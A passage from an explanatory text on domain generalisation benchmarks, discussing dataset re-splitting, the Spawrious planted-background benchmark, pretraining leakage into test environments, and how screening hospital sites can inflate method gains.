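The control shows that splitting the data does not by itself raise the error. All the scenes come from the same collection in the same format, which rules out many of the differences between hospital databases. But Navarro and colleagues trained no model on the held-out kind of scene, so their figures combine the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the scenes. The naive model never receives other road users as input, so removing them can't affect it. Its error still rose by 12.3 percent, so crowded scenes must differ in other ways too. Its error fell on the unusual roads, which are mostly straight. Those scenes are probably easier, in which case the 13 percent understates how much the shift harmed the other models' performance.

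A better comparison might need no further training. The reported overlap between the test sets implies that about 1,000 of the scenes held out for each property are also in the random test set. The random-split models trained on the same number of scenes, but of all kinds, so their error on those scenes would provide a mixed-to-test reference.

Re-splitting also limits which kinds of shift a benchmark can contain. Selecting scenes by road layout changes P(X) but not P(Y|X), because road layout is one of the models' inputs. To change P(Y|X), the selection must also depend on the outcome, as when Zhang and colleagues dropped patients according to both sex and survival.

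### Planted backgrounds in realistic images

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, used an image generator to make 152,064 realistic pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In the simpler version, each breed has its own usual background, which appears in 97 percent of its pictures in one training environment and 87 percent in the other. In the test, each breed appears against a background it never had in training.

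All methods correctly classified 98 to 99 percent of new pictures from the training environments. With a ResNet-50, average accuracy on the test pictures across six versions of the task was 70.2 percent for ERM, 71.9 for IRM, 72.6 for Group DRO and 77.5 for CORAL. Unlike most natural splits, this benchmark shows clear differences between the methods. However, the ranking depends on the network. MMD-AAE was the best of six methods with a smaller network, almost nine points above ERM, but tied with ERM on the ResNet-50.

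Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how badly ERM did, which may favour other methods. Their harder type of task links two breeds with two backgrounds, such as bulldogs and dachshunds with dirt and jungle, and reverses the link in the test. Which of the two breeds appears on dirt can change between training environments, but the backgrounds predict the pair of breeds perfectly in both, so comparing the strength of this link across environments gives no sign that it is unstable. A benchmark meant to test such comparisons should vary every planted link across training environments.

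### When the model has already seen the test environment

The networks in *Spawrious* were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dog breeds. This is a general problem for domain generalisation benchmarks, because an environment absent from the benchmark's training data may be present in the pretraining data.

Yu and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing two ways of training a pretrained ResNet-50. *Linear probing* trains only the last layer, so the model depends mostly on what it learned in pretraining. *Fine-tuning* trains the whole network on the benchmark's data. On OfficeHome, which contains pictures of household and office objects, linear probing reached 67.9 percent in unseen environments and fine-tuning reached 65.5 percent, so learning more from the training environments had not helped. On the sketches in PACS, which look very different from ImageNet's photographs,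 fine-tuning reached 77.1 percent and linear probing reached 45.9 percent.

This doesn't prove that pretraining leaked information about the test environments, because fine-tuning can also damage good pretrained features. But the advantage of linear probing was usually larger in environments that resembled ImageNet, and it disappeared when Yu and colleagues used networks pretrained on the same images without their labels.

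Yu and colleagues then ranked ten methods again, with label-free pretraining and, on the larger datasets, two test environments per model. On the ResNet-50, Fishr fell from third to eighth place, below ERM, and RSC rose from seventh to second. SWAD, which averages a network's weights during training, stayed first. Some of these changes in rank must be noise, because the averages of the methods ranked fourth to tenth are within 1.4 points of each other. They recommend label-free pretraining or training from scratch.

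Neither is practical for a model like CLIP, whose pretraining data came from across the web. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, found that a score for how unfamiliar images are does a poor job of separating the environments within a standard benchmark. They instead fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, tested it on 33 other datasets, and scored each one by how far its images and class names are from ImageNet's. The model performed worse on more distant datasets (a correlation of −0.76). With the image score alone, the correlation was only −0.10, so new class names account for much of the pattern. A hospital split adds no new class names, because the outcome stays the same.

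Son and colleagues also trained CLIP to forget the picture styles in DomainNet, another benchmark. Its accuracy fell by 9.6 points on average on DomainNet, but also by 5.6 points on the 33 other datasets. Much of the loss therefore came from general damage to the model, so it only roughly approximates a model that never saw those styles.

For hospital data, the risk depends on what the model was pretrained on. A network pretrained on everyday photographs has probably learned little about Spanish X-rays. But if a model was pretrained on the public intensive care databases, none of them can serve as unseen test data. Testing it properly would require private records, or records from after its training data ended.

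### The cost of screening

Keeping only splits where an oracle leads makes method comparisons more informative but, like the selection in WILDS, hides how often sites differ. It can also make a method look more useful than it is. Suppose a researcher screens 20 hospitals and finds a harmful shift at four. A new method beats ERM by 5 points at those four but loses 1 point at the other 16, because it discards information that was useful there. A benchmark built from the four hospitals would show a gain of 5 points, while the average gain over all 20 would be 0.2 points.

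The researcher can avoid this by publishing the oracle comparison for every site screened, including the rejected ones, and by running the final methods on a random sample of the rejected sites. If the 20 hospitals were a random sample, readers could also estimate how common harmful shifts are.
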